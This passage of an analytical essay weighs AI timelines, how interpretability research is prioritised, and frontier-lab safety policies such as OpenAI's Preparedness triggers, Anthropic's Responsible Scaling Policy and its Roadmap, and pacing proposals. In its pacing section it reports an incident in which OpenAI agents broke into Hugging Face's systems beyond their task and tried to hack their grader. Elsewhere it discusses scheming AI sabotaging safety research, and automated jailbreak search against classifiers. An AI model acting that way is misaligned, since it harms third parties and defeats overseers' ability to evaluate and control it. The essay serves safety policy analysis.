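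These are relative gains, so a 40 percent increase could raise a 10 percent chance of success to 14 percent. The two directions also seem to be reversed in the summary. In Cook's worked example, which assumes a 10 percent chance of success if AGI arrived that year, replanning for short timelines raises utility by 20 percent, from 0.178 to 0.213. Replanning for medium timelines raises it by 35 percent, from 0.127 to 0.172. This matches Cook's discussion, in which the people with the most to gain are those wrongly confident in short timelines, who spend money early that could have grown.

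Cook found almost no benefit from replanning when the probability given to short timelines shifts by less than 10 percentage points, and very little even when it shifts between 40 and 60 percent. A funder that already takes both short and long timelines seriously therefore doesn't need to rewrite its budget every time forecasters revise their dates, which they have done often.

A definite warning shortly before AGI could be more valuable than a better long-range forecast. Cook and Corlouer modelled a "fire alarm" from which the funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive. The funder's utility was 36 percent higher than with no alarm when it had six months' notice and could spend 10 percent of its money in that time, and 56 percent higher when it had a year's notice and could spend 20 percent. These gains depend on useful research being available to fund at short notice, so somebody would have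 to prepare the projects in advance.

### Which scenarios deserve extra weight

A team that knows the probabilities may still want to give some scenarios extra weight, because its work could make more difference in them. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that early scenarios deserve more attention than their probability alone would justify. He assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work done. An extra year of work then adds less in later scenarios, where many other people will have time to work on the problem.

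Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. The value of work aimed at the early scenario, divided by the value of work aimed at the late one, is

(*p*ₑ/*p*ₗ) × (*n*ₑ/*n*ₗ) × (*r*ₗ/*r*ₑ),

where *e* and *l* stand for early and late. The probability of each scenario is *p*, the relevance of today's work to it is *n*, and the total resources it will eventually receive are *r*. He asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. The medians gave 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so early-scenario work was about three times as valuable even though the early scenario was much less likely. But the researchers disagreed so much that combining their lowest guesses gives 0.12 and combining their highest gives 153.

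The answer changes if work today also attracts more work later. The ratio is then the relative probability multiplied by how much more work people have already done on the late scenario, which was three times as much by the median estimate. The result, 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, slightly favours the late scenario. With the same factor of three, the ratio would favour the early scenario if its probability were above one in four, and many current forecasts put the probability of AI arriving before 2035 much higher than that.

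A more recent post on the blog Multiplier, based on arguments from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, gives two reasons to prioritize early scenarios. The first is that if AI comes soon, few people will have had time to work on the problem, so each person's contribution will count for more. The second is that early scenarios are easier to predict, because researchers probably already know which companies will build the AI and roughly how.

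The post compares starting a policy job now with first spending 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make each later year of work 40 percent more useful. It uses Greenblatt's rough view of when the most important decisions about AI will happen: 15 percent before 2029, 45 percent from 2029 to 2036 and the rest later. The degree is assumed to make no difference after 2036, so taking it scores 1.4 × 45 = 63, while starting work at once scores 15 + 45 = 60. The post then counts work before 2029 as three times as effective, which makes starting at once clearly better. A multiplier of just 1.2 would cancel the degree's advantage, though the post's multipliers may, by its own account, be totally wrong.

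Delaney adds in *What timelines to act on* that it is easier to switch from a short plan to a long one than the other way round, because a team that finds it has more time can use some of it to replan. This is a good argument for starting with programme A in the example. The argument is weaker for work that takes many years, which a team can't speed up at the end.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) replies that later scenarios give people more time to build up money, researchers and understanding. The effective altruism community, which funds much AI safety work, has historically grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. Eight years of growth at those rates would multiply its resources two- to sixfold. A funder would also struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully within a year or two, since setting up organisations and training researchers takes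 time.

The reply also points out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the world that follows is a good one. In *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, the newsletter version of the note, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill each estimated how good the future would be without a takeover. Taylor's estimate was 1.29 times as high if AI research was fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027, and MacAskill's was 1.54 times as high. They thought an early date made it more likely that a few people would seize power, while a much later one would give authoritarian countries more influence. But they also said they could easily have reached the opposite result on a different day.

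In the worked example, suppose that if the threshold comes in eight years, other people will achieve some share of either programme's benefit anyway. A becomes the better choice once that share passes 39 percent, because much of B's benefit would have happened without the team. If success in the late scenario is also worth 1.29 to 1.54 times as much, the share has to pass 53 to 60 percent before A is better. The two sides therefore disagree largely about how much safety research other people will do in the next eight years, which is hard to forecast but at least partly visible in hiring and funding.

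The best choice also depends on who is making it. Forethought concludes that experienced researchers who can start now should probably concentrate on early scenarios, while funders trying to prevent a takeover should plan for dates closer to 2035. Delaney suggests that staff at AI companies focus on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they agreed about the probabilities. Ord likewise recommends that different people prepare for different dates. An interpretability team could follow this advice by assigning most of its experienced staff to tools for current models and a few people to longer projects.

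### Which research AI will speed up first

All these calculations become less certain if AI starts doing safety research. A six-year programme might then take only a few months, so there would be less reason to begin it now. But AI could speed up capabilities research more, or sooner. If capabilities research became ten times as fast in 2030 and safety research only in 2032, then in those two years developers would complete 20 years' worth of capabilities work at today's pace, while safety researchers would complete two years' worth of safety work.

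One 2026 forecast tried to predict the order in which AI would speed up different research areas tenfold. It covered five areas of safety, including interpretability, and five of capabilities. Each area received a score from 1 to 10 on seven factors:

- how long its tasks take
- how clear its feedback is
- how much data is available for training AI to do the work
- how far it depends on engineering instead of new insights
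- how little it is limited by computing power
- how strong the commercial incentive is
- how little damage a scheming AI, one that secretly pursues its own aims, could do to the work

The forecaster weighted the factors by importance and added up the scores. Capabilities research scored higher overall than safety research. Safety research needs less computing power, but that advantage was too small to change the result. The areas most likely to speed up early were training efficiency and agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. Both have clear measures of success and obvious commercial value. Among the safety areas, tests for dangerous capabilities and AI control, which tries to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned, scored highest. Alignment theory came last because it depends on insight and its progress is hard to verify.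 Interpretability therefore falls somewhere between these areas.

The ranking is a structured guess. The forecaster spent about a week on it, chose the weights and scores by judgement, and warned that the conclusions were sensitive to both. The scores don't account for how much of the work can run in parallel, where people would remain a bottleneck, or what happens when AI automates only part of a job. A jump in AI's abilities might also speed up every area at nearly the same time, which would make the order unimportant.

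Adding up the scores is also a problem because a high score on one factor can make up for a very low one on another. With equal weights, an area that scored 10 on six factors and 1 on feedback would average 8.7 and rank above an area that scored 8 on everything. Yet if nobody can tell good results from bad ones, AI may not speed up real progress at all. One reader objected that major advances in capabilities, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, needed creativity too. The forecaster agreed that the ranking would be much less relevant if the path to AGI depended on a new approach.

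Still, the general conclusion is plausible, because it fits the evidence that AI does best on work with checkable answers. It also suggests that interpretability researchers could get help from AI sooner by making work in their field easier to check, for example through tests with planted faults.

### What can wait for AI help

Suppose AI that makes research ten times as fast arrives in two years. If a team starts programme B today, it will do two years of the work by then and finish the remaining four years' worth in another five months, for a total of 2.4 years. If the team waits for the AI, it will finish after 2.6 years. Two years of human effort would bring the result forward by only about ten weeks, so the team would do better to spend that time on something else, such as programme A.

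Tracing circuits by hand and labelling individual neurons are good tasks to postpone. Both involve a lot of repetitive work, and researchers can check a label by testing whether it predicts when the neuron will be active. Saving money for this work also makes sense, because a funder can pay for many copies of a capable AI at once but can't train human researchers that quickly.

Waiting causes a much longer delay when part of the programme takes a fixed amount of calendar time. If two of B's six years can't be shortened, a team that does that part first will still finish in 2.4 years, while a team that waits will need 4.4. For interpretability, the fixed part includes the year it takes to check a tool's sealed findings against the faults that users discover. AI can speed up the analysis of the results but can't shorten that year. Training researchers and building trust between safety teams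 and the people who decide on releases also take time that AI may not shorten much.

The team also can't rely on the help arriving before the danger. AI that makes research ten times as fast may be close to AI that can automate the development of its successors, which is one of the candidate thresholds for needing interpretability. In the example, if both arrive in two years, B is too late whether the team starts now or waits. The case for waiting therefore depends on there being a period when AI is good enough to help but not yet dangerous. Forethought expects such a period to be more likely if AI arrives later, so waiting makes least sense in the early scenario.

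An AI with hidden aims could sabotage the research meant to expose it, or do the work badly in ways that people wouldn't notice. Before researchers can trust AI to help, they therefore need a way to detect sabotage that doesn't depend on what that AI tells them. If people instead had to review everything, and the review took a fifth of the time the research originally took, the programme would be only five times as fast even if the AI worked instantly.

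Human researchers can also do things now that will make AI more useful later. The 2026 forecast recommends writing detailed research proposals, building benchmarks for safety research and keeping records of failed experiments, which rarely appear in published papers. It also suggests that a company could let safety researchers use each new model for a month before using it to improve capabilities. If the model made safety research ten times as fast, that month would be equal to ten months at the old pace, but the company would have to hold back its own capabilities research.

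## Dated goals and capability triggers in company safety policies

A company can divide its research effort sensibly and still build a dangerous model before its safety tools are ready. Companies have tried to address this risk with dated goals, in which they promise to have a tool by a given day, and capability triggers, in which they promise to delay further development or release once a model reaches a capability threshold, until the tool exists.

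### What each rule needs from a forecast

A dated goal protects people only if its date falls before models reach the capability threshold, so whoever sets it needs a forecast of when that will happen and an accurate estimate of how long the research will take. If capabilities arrive early or the research runs late, the goal itself does not stop the company from releasing the model.

A capability trigger depends much less on dates. In terms of the inequality *L* < *T*, it sets the delay at

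*d* = *L* − *T*

when the tool is late, and at zero when it isn't. The company doesn't need to know *T* in advance, but it needs tests that show when a model has reached the threshold, and it must be willing to wait. With Amodei's figures for interpretability, the wait would be three to nine years.

Early warning lets a company start building safeguards sooner, which shortens any pause at a capability threshold. If a safeguard takes a year to build and the company starts when the threshold is six months away, it will have to pause for six months. Testing also has to keep up with the models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Its changelog records that in 2024 the company began repeating its full tests after six months of improvements to a model instead of three, because the shorter interval had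 left its teams too little time to test thoroughly.

At their recent rate of growth, time horizons would roughly triple between six-monthly tests, so a model could pass a threshold well before the next test. A company can guard against this by setting its trigger some way below the dangerous level. Anthropic originally used a sixfold buffer but dropped it in 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

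### OpenAI's four-year goal

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Alignment here meant ensuring that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intentions. OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive before the end of the decade, but did not explain how that forecast led to the July 2027 deadline.

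OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it at very large scale. The team would need to tell whether the system was honest or only pretending to be, and interpretability was one possible check. But Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, called interpretability "neither necessary, nor sufficient" in the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He thought researchers might solve alignment by studying behaviour alone, though he said it would be crazy not to look inside the models too. Unlike Amodei's later goal, OpenAI's deadline therefore didn't depend on a single tool.

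OpenAI also defined success for the team as producing evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety communities. That standard is vague, but it would have left the final judgement to people outside the company.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, about ten months into its 48-month goal, as Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. The company had promised the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to that amount and that managers routinely refused its requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

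One of these people said that OpenAI had never explained how to count the 20 percent. The figure could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent every year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years with the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, the company could have given the team little compute until mid-2026 without breaking its promise. The promised compute would also have become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company bought more computers. If the total doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 total would be 2.5 percent of the total three years later.

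This history shows that a distant deadline is a poor way to secure resources. The deadline was still more than three years away, so nobody could yet say that OpenAI had missed it. The team produced one notable paper, on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but Kahn's sources said that a lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. Most of the sources said the shortage got worse after Sutskever voted to remove chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, though one said it had existed from the start. OpenAI ended the attempt too early to show whether four years would have been enough.

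### Anthropic's first triggers

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, two months after OpenAI set its goal. The policy used capability triggers, which Anthropic (2026) calls "if-then" commitments in a post on the policy's history. If a model passed a certain capability level, the company had to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The policy described the next levels in detail but left the later ones largely undefined.

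Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time, with an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover any competitor that was passing, or about to pass, one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The pledge was therefore always weaker than it sounded. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection.

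A capability trigger first fired in May 2025. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a forum post from that month, cites a TIME report that Claude Opus 4 might help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include classifiers that block dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model. Earlier that month, it had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. It argued that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to put an unguarded model in many people's hands. That argument is sensible, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company that changes a requirement just before it has to meet it is fixing a flaw or avoiding the work.

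Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy's third version, thinks the trigger did a lot of good. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that Anthropic would not have achieved such strong protection against jailbreaks without something very like the policy. The classifiers required work from many departments with other priorities, including those that ran the production systems and those that handled customer complaints. These departments cooperated because the requirement was public and had the leadership's support, which Karnofsky calls a "forcing function".

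The trigger was less successful as a way to measure risk. Anthropic had activated the safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic says its models pass most of the quick tests, and that more informative studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. The evidence was enough for a cautious company to act on, but too weak to persuade competitors or governments to do the same.

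Higher thresholds created a worse problem. People at Anthropic generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed attackers at those levels, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down almost as much. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he didn't think the company had made any unreasonable calls. A trigger works badly when the company measuring the threshold would suffer greatly from crossing it.

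### The change to public goals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. It turned many of the old requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, and the company no longer promises to follow these if others do not. The policy kept the existing ASL-3 protections and added regular risk reports. It also introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals, mostly with target dates. The company describes these goals as "not hard commitments".

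Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor at that level can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither condition covers a close race with a less careful competitor. In April the company added that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it did not promise to.

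The company's main reason was competition. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Karnofsky wrote that he didn't believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy.

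Williams and Freund were at first rather negative, because the old pledge had made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards and an actual pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. They feared that other companies would weaken their own policies without adding the same transparency. They also argued that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation. They later became more positive, partly because they had never thought a pause likely and preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They still objected that the company sets its own goals and grades its own progress. Among other things, they suggested a minimum level of staffing or investment for the Roadmap's goals, which would address the weakness that hurt OpenAI's team.

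The old requirements were based on what would make the risk low. For the new goals in the Roadmap, Karnofsky and colleagues asked the people who would do the work whether they thought each goal was achievable. Karnofsky compares this to running a faster 5K by aiming for a personal record instead of a world record. Staff may well work harder towards a target they can reach. But the deadline argument requires a date based on *T*, and the date of an achievable goal depends mostly on the lead time *L*, so Anthropic could meet every goal on time and still lack the tool it needs.

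Anthropic writes in the Roadmap that AI could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. The company expects to have met most of its goals by then, but its largest security goal has a target date of 1 July 2027.

Anthropic has also struggled to define this threshold, which it concedes "has proven difficult to operationalize". In 2025 it used two levels, one for automating the work of an entry-level researcher and another for dramatically accelerating AI progress. Version 3.0 of its policy replaced both with the ability to make two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year. Under version 3.4, in effect by July 2026, the threshold is met if either a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of progress doubles. The doubling must be plausibly due to automation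 and likely to lead to further acceleration.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed falls almost exactly at this threshold, but the estimate is very uncertain. If crossing the threshold triggered a pause, that decision would depend heavily on a disputed measurement. Less depends on the measurement under the current policy. At the threshold, Anthropic plans to carry out several Roadmap goals, publish risk reports with outside review, and assess its models in a way that makes meaningful use of interpretability, but development doesn't have to wait for the interpretability results.

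### How the Roadmap's goals turned out

The table shows the goals that had ended by 19 October 2026, when Anthropic last updated the Roadmap. Most of the details come from Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive that preserves the original wording.

| Goal | Original date | Stated confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | high | two under way by 2 April |
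| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | high | finished 29 March |
| Plan an extremely secure research network | 15 May 2026 | none given | moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | none given | declared complete 8 July |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | none given | achieved |
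| Assess and oversee Claude's alignment | 1 October 2026 | high for some parts, moderate for others | partly achieved, retired 19 October |
| Automate the search for jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | moderate | completed 6 October 2026 |

Automated red-teaming was the clearest success and finished 12 weeks early. Anthropic wanted an internal method of finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. It tested its automated system on the same eight questions as the bounty, against three generations of the classifiers that guard against biological weapons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and tied in the other. It took one or two days, compared with weeks to months for the bounties.

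The research network was delayed by four and a half months. Anthropic said it had moved the staff to more basic security improvements, which it expected to reduce risk more. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". The final prototype tested how much isolation would slow researchers down, but the team did little work on the corresponding physical security. Changing priorities may have been the right decision, and a more rigid rule would have made it harder, but the same flexibility would let a company postpone any goal that became inconvenient.

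In May the company also decided not to set a follow-up goal on data retention, because it had begun a major project in that area and thought other internal processes would put enough pressure on staff. Even if the work continued, outsiders no longer had a date they could check.

The alignment goal matters most for interpretability. It concerned Claude's Constitution, which describes the character and principles Anthropic wants its models to have. The goal had several parts, and Anthropic's update covers some more fully than others.

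| Part of the alignment goal | Stated confidence | What Anthropic reported in October |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the public Constitution up to date | moderate | done |
| Check a sample of training data against it | moderate | done, but found nothing new, so no longer routine |
| Assess models' behaviour and publish the findings | high | done for all assessed models |
| Use interpretability to learn more than behavioural tests can show | moderate | evidence from interpretability in all recent system cards |
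| Thoroughly test the company's arguments that its models are aligned | high | done, but less extensively than intended |

Anthropic admitted only one shortfall, in a part it had been highly confident of achieving. It had planned to test its assessment methods on models deliberately trained to be misaligned, but did less of this than intended.

It is harder to judge whether the company met the interpretability part of the goal, which was to produce "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". In October the company said that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and featured in all recent system cards, the documents that accompany new models. This is progress towards routine use. But the interpretability evidence in a system card may only confirm what other tests have found, and the company didn't say in the update how often the evidence added anything.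 Even fully meeting the original goal would have fallen far short of Amodei's 2027 goal of reliably detecting most problems.

Anthropic explained its moderate confidence by saying that applying interpretability techniques to a new frontier model might take longer than the time available before the model's first release. Even an existing tool can therefore be ready too late for each new model. The lead time for interpretability has to include adapting the tool and analysing the results, and a fast release schedule leaves less time for both.

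Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after its due date, saying it wanted to reflect on which goals would be most effective for alignment. Its only remaining dated promise in this area is to update the public Constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. The Roadmap still lists consistent alignment audits among the things the company expects to have achieved by the time AI can automate research, possibly in early 2027. The new priorities that the interpretability team described in December could help in writing a replacement goal.

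### Why some goals were easier to meet

Most of the completed goals were tasks the company could finish by assigning enough people. Staff can write a report or start a project without discovering anything new. Building a prototype is less certain, but engineers can usually list the parts and see which are missing.

Automated red-teaming fits this explanation less well. When Anthropic set the goal, it described the work as "a research problem" on which progress might be hard to predict. But the team had a technical path in mind and a human benchmark to beat, and it could test each attempt by checking whether the classifier let the answer through. AI is also good at work with quick feedback, which may explain why Anthropic met the goal early.

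Progress in alignment research is harder to measure. An interpretability team can't count the hidden faults it has failed to find, and when an oversight process finds nothing, either the training data may be sound or the process may be weak. Anthropic's training data check flagged nothing new, even when the company repeated it. A better goal for interpretability would name a benchmark in advance, as the red-teaming goal does, and a test with planted faults could provide one.

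This explanation rests on very few cases. Anthropic at least broadly achieved six of the seven goals, but even if the seven were independent trials with the same chance of success, that chance could be anywhere from about 42 to 99 percent. Only one of the seven concerned alignment. Of the two goals with moderate confidence in a central part, Anthropic achieved one and partly achieved the other, which would be unsurprising whether "moderate" meant 30 percent or 70. Anthropic also chose goals it thought achievable and judged the results itself, both of which make a high success rate more likely.

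By 1 January 2027, the company aims to have a system that investigates cyberattacks with little or no human help, and central records of all its critical AI development work. The results will provide more evidence about dated goals, but little about whether a deadline can speed up interpretability, because both are mainly engineering goals.

### Triggers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic reports that within months of its first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. Google DeepMind's framework also links safeguards to levels of capability. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

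OpenAI has kept its capability triggers. In its *Preparedness Framework v2*, introduced in April 2025 with *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company promises not to deploy very capable models until it has built safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. The framework sets separate High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A separate document from May 2026 explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, but OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

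The required safeguards depend on how a company uses the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains that a High rating in biology calls for security controls and, before outside release, protection against misuse. A High rating in cybersecurity probably also calls for protection against misalignment when OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company. In 2025 OpenAI had not specified what a Critical rating would require. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

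OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is the closest to Anthropic's threshold for automated research, but much higher. According to the definition quoted in *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a model reaches the threshold if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold requires only a doubling of the pace. At five times the 2024 pace, waiting three months for confirmation would allow 15 months' worth of progress. The post also objects that OpenAI hasn't defined a generation or "several months".

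As a replacement, the post proposes halting when an independent body judges that METR's 50 percent time horizon has passed two months. If that means two working months, a 27-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would reach that length in about 13 months, around the end of 2027. This rule is clearer, but timing people on such long tasks is slow, so the independent body would need to start preparing its test long before it expected the horizon to reach two months.

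OpenAI has already had to apply its cybersecurity trigger. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model still in development. A model is rated Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from only a general instruction. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. By 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had concluded that the model met the threshold.

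OpenAI had little warning, because the worrying results had come in over only a few days, and it had to work out much of its response when the model already existed. On 18 August it announced that it was also rewriting the framework (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). Around the same time, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team that assessed catastrophic risks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI said the team remained. A trigger needs experienced people to run the tests, so whether the team still exists directly affects how well the next trigger will work.

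Even so, the response delayed OpenAI's training and cost the company money. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the newest models the company intended to release. The largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. New monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. The monitoring begins with classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, so the safeguards already include a simple tool related to interpretability.

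OpenAI attributed the pause both to the trigger and to a recent incident in which another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is hard to say whether a worrying test result alone would have led to the same pause. Most of the safeguards, such as isolated test environments and wider monitoring, were things engineers could build within weeks. If OpenAI had required a reliable scan for hidden deception before continuing, it would have had to wait for a tool that nobody yet knows how to build.

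## Slowing capability development to give research time

Premise 5 of the deadline argument assumes that the date when AI reaches the threshold won't be delayed to give the research more time. In April 2025 Amodei came close to accepting this. He doubted that companies would slow down to address risk, and he mainly wanted interpretability research to go faster. By November 2026 he was asking for a legal speed limit on AI development and had postponed training Anthropic's next model.

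Supporters use the term "pacing" for deliberately slowing capability growth so that safety work can keep up. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes this from a pause, which halts progress and restarts it later. Pacing means choosing a speed and changing it as confidence in security rises or falls. Leicht complains that nobody has settled how pacing would work in practice.

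### How Amodei came to favour a slowdown

The idea gained support inside AI companies before Amodei took it up. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published in July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that the signatories included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They wanted the "option to buy time", because competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

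In September Amodei went further and wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly. One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building the next generation. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, which supports his claim of faster progress for at least that company.

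His other reason was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. As Amodei describes it, a swarm of agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the program that graded its performance. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

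That fear is itself a forecast that a capability could arrive as early as March 2027. The capability is narrower than the "powerful AI" of his earlier essays. In 2025 he thought interpretability was the most likely source of evidence strong enough to justify a slowdown, but he was eventually persuaded by something agents had visibly done.

### What researchers would do with the time

Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when others first proposed it, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models show the faults researchers want to understand, so he believes "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

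He gives no figures for the reduction, but his reasoning applies well to interpretability. Researchers could hardly have studied how a model recognises a test before models did so. Slower progress would also narrow the capability gap between the models a new tool is developed on and the models it is later used on. At half the recent rate, time horizons would grow less than sixfold during an 18-month project instead of 32-fold.

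Delaying capability development helps research only if the research lacks time. Some interpretability work needs calendar time, such as the year-long check of a tool's sealed findings. A fixed delay would also give Anthropic more time to apply its techniques to each new model.

A shortage of people is harder to fix with a delay of a few months because training a researcher takes years, but companies can reassign existing staff much sooner. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic used its recent training delay to move more people into security and monitoring, where they found and fixed over 18,000 security issues. This is a concrete example of how a company can use the time, though the number doesn't show how serious the issues were, and the work wasn't interpretability.

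Extra time gives safety researchers no more computing power unless a company also changes how it divides its compute. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose slowing development by making that change. In their illustration, a company cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 percent of its compute and raises other research, which includes safety, from 4 to 11 percent. This would have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team, whose members complained of a compute shortage. It might help interpretability less, since Amodei thought many parts of that work didn't need huge computing resources.

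Researchers also need access to strong models, which a badly designed slowdown could take away. If a company stops training, its safety team can study only the models it already has, whereas finishing a model and then waiting gives the team a new model and time to examine it.

The rules of the wait also affect how much the team can do. annawang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) proposes that a company use a new version of a model only for safety testing until a fixed number of days after registering it with an auditor. The number would start at 10 and might rise to 90, because faults that involve swarms or long tasks take longer to find. Anthropic's rule, by contrast, bans only research aimed at improving capabilities, so its interpretability team could use the new model as an assistant during the wait. If the model doubled the team's speed, the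 team could do 120 days' work in 60.

### How much delay a waiting period causes

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and pacing more generally. The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

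Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said the company would wait longer if its safety and security work wasn't ready. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main aims were to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment.

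A 60-day wait slows research by much less than 60 days, because the company keeps working with its previous model. Suppose each new model makes research 20 percent faster than the last. With the new model, the company would do 72 days' worth of work at the old pace in 60 days, instead of 60. It can make up the missing 12 days' worth in 10 days once the wait ends. The delay grows when successive models differ more, and it accumulates over several generations.

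The AI Futures Project has estimated the total delay with its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that a 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model and estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Because the two analyses share a model, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right, and the model had recently failed to predict the speed-up at Anthropic.

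The table compares these delays with the favourable version of Amodei's 2025 figures, in which interpretability has a five-year lead time and the threshold is two years away. The last column uses Cook's best guess about the returns to research spending. For waiting periods, the table shows the delay to white-collar automation, the milestone closest to Amodei's "powerful AI".

| Measure | Estimated delay | Speed-up research still needs | Budget needed |
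|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 2.5 times | 21 times |
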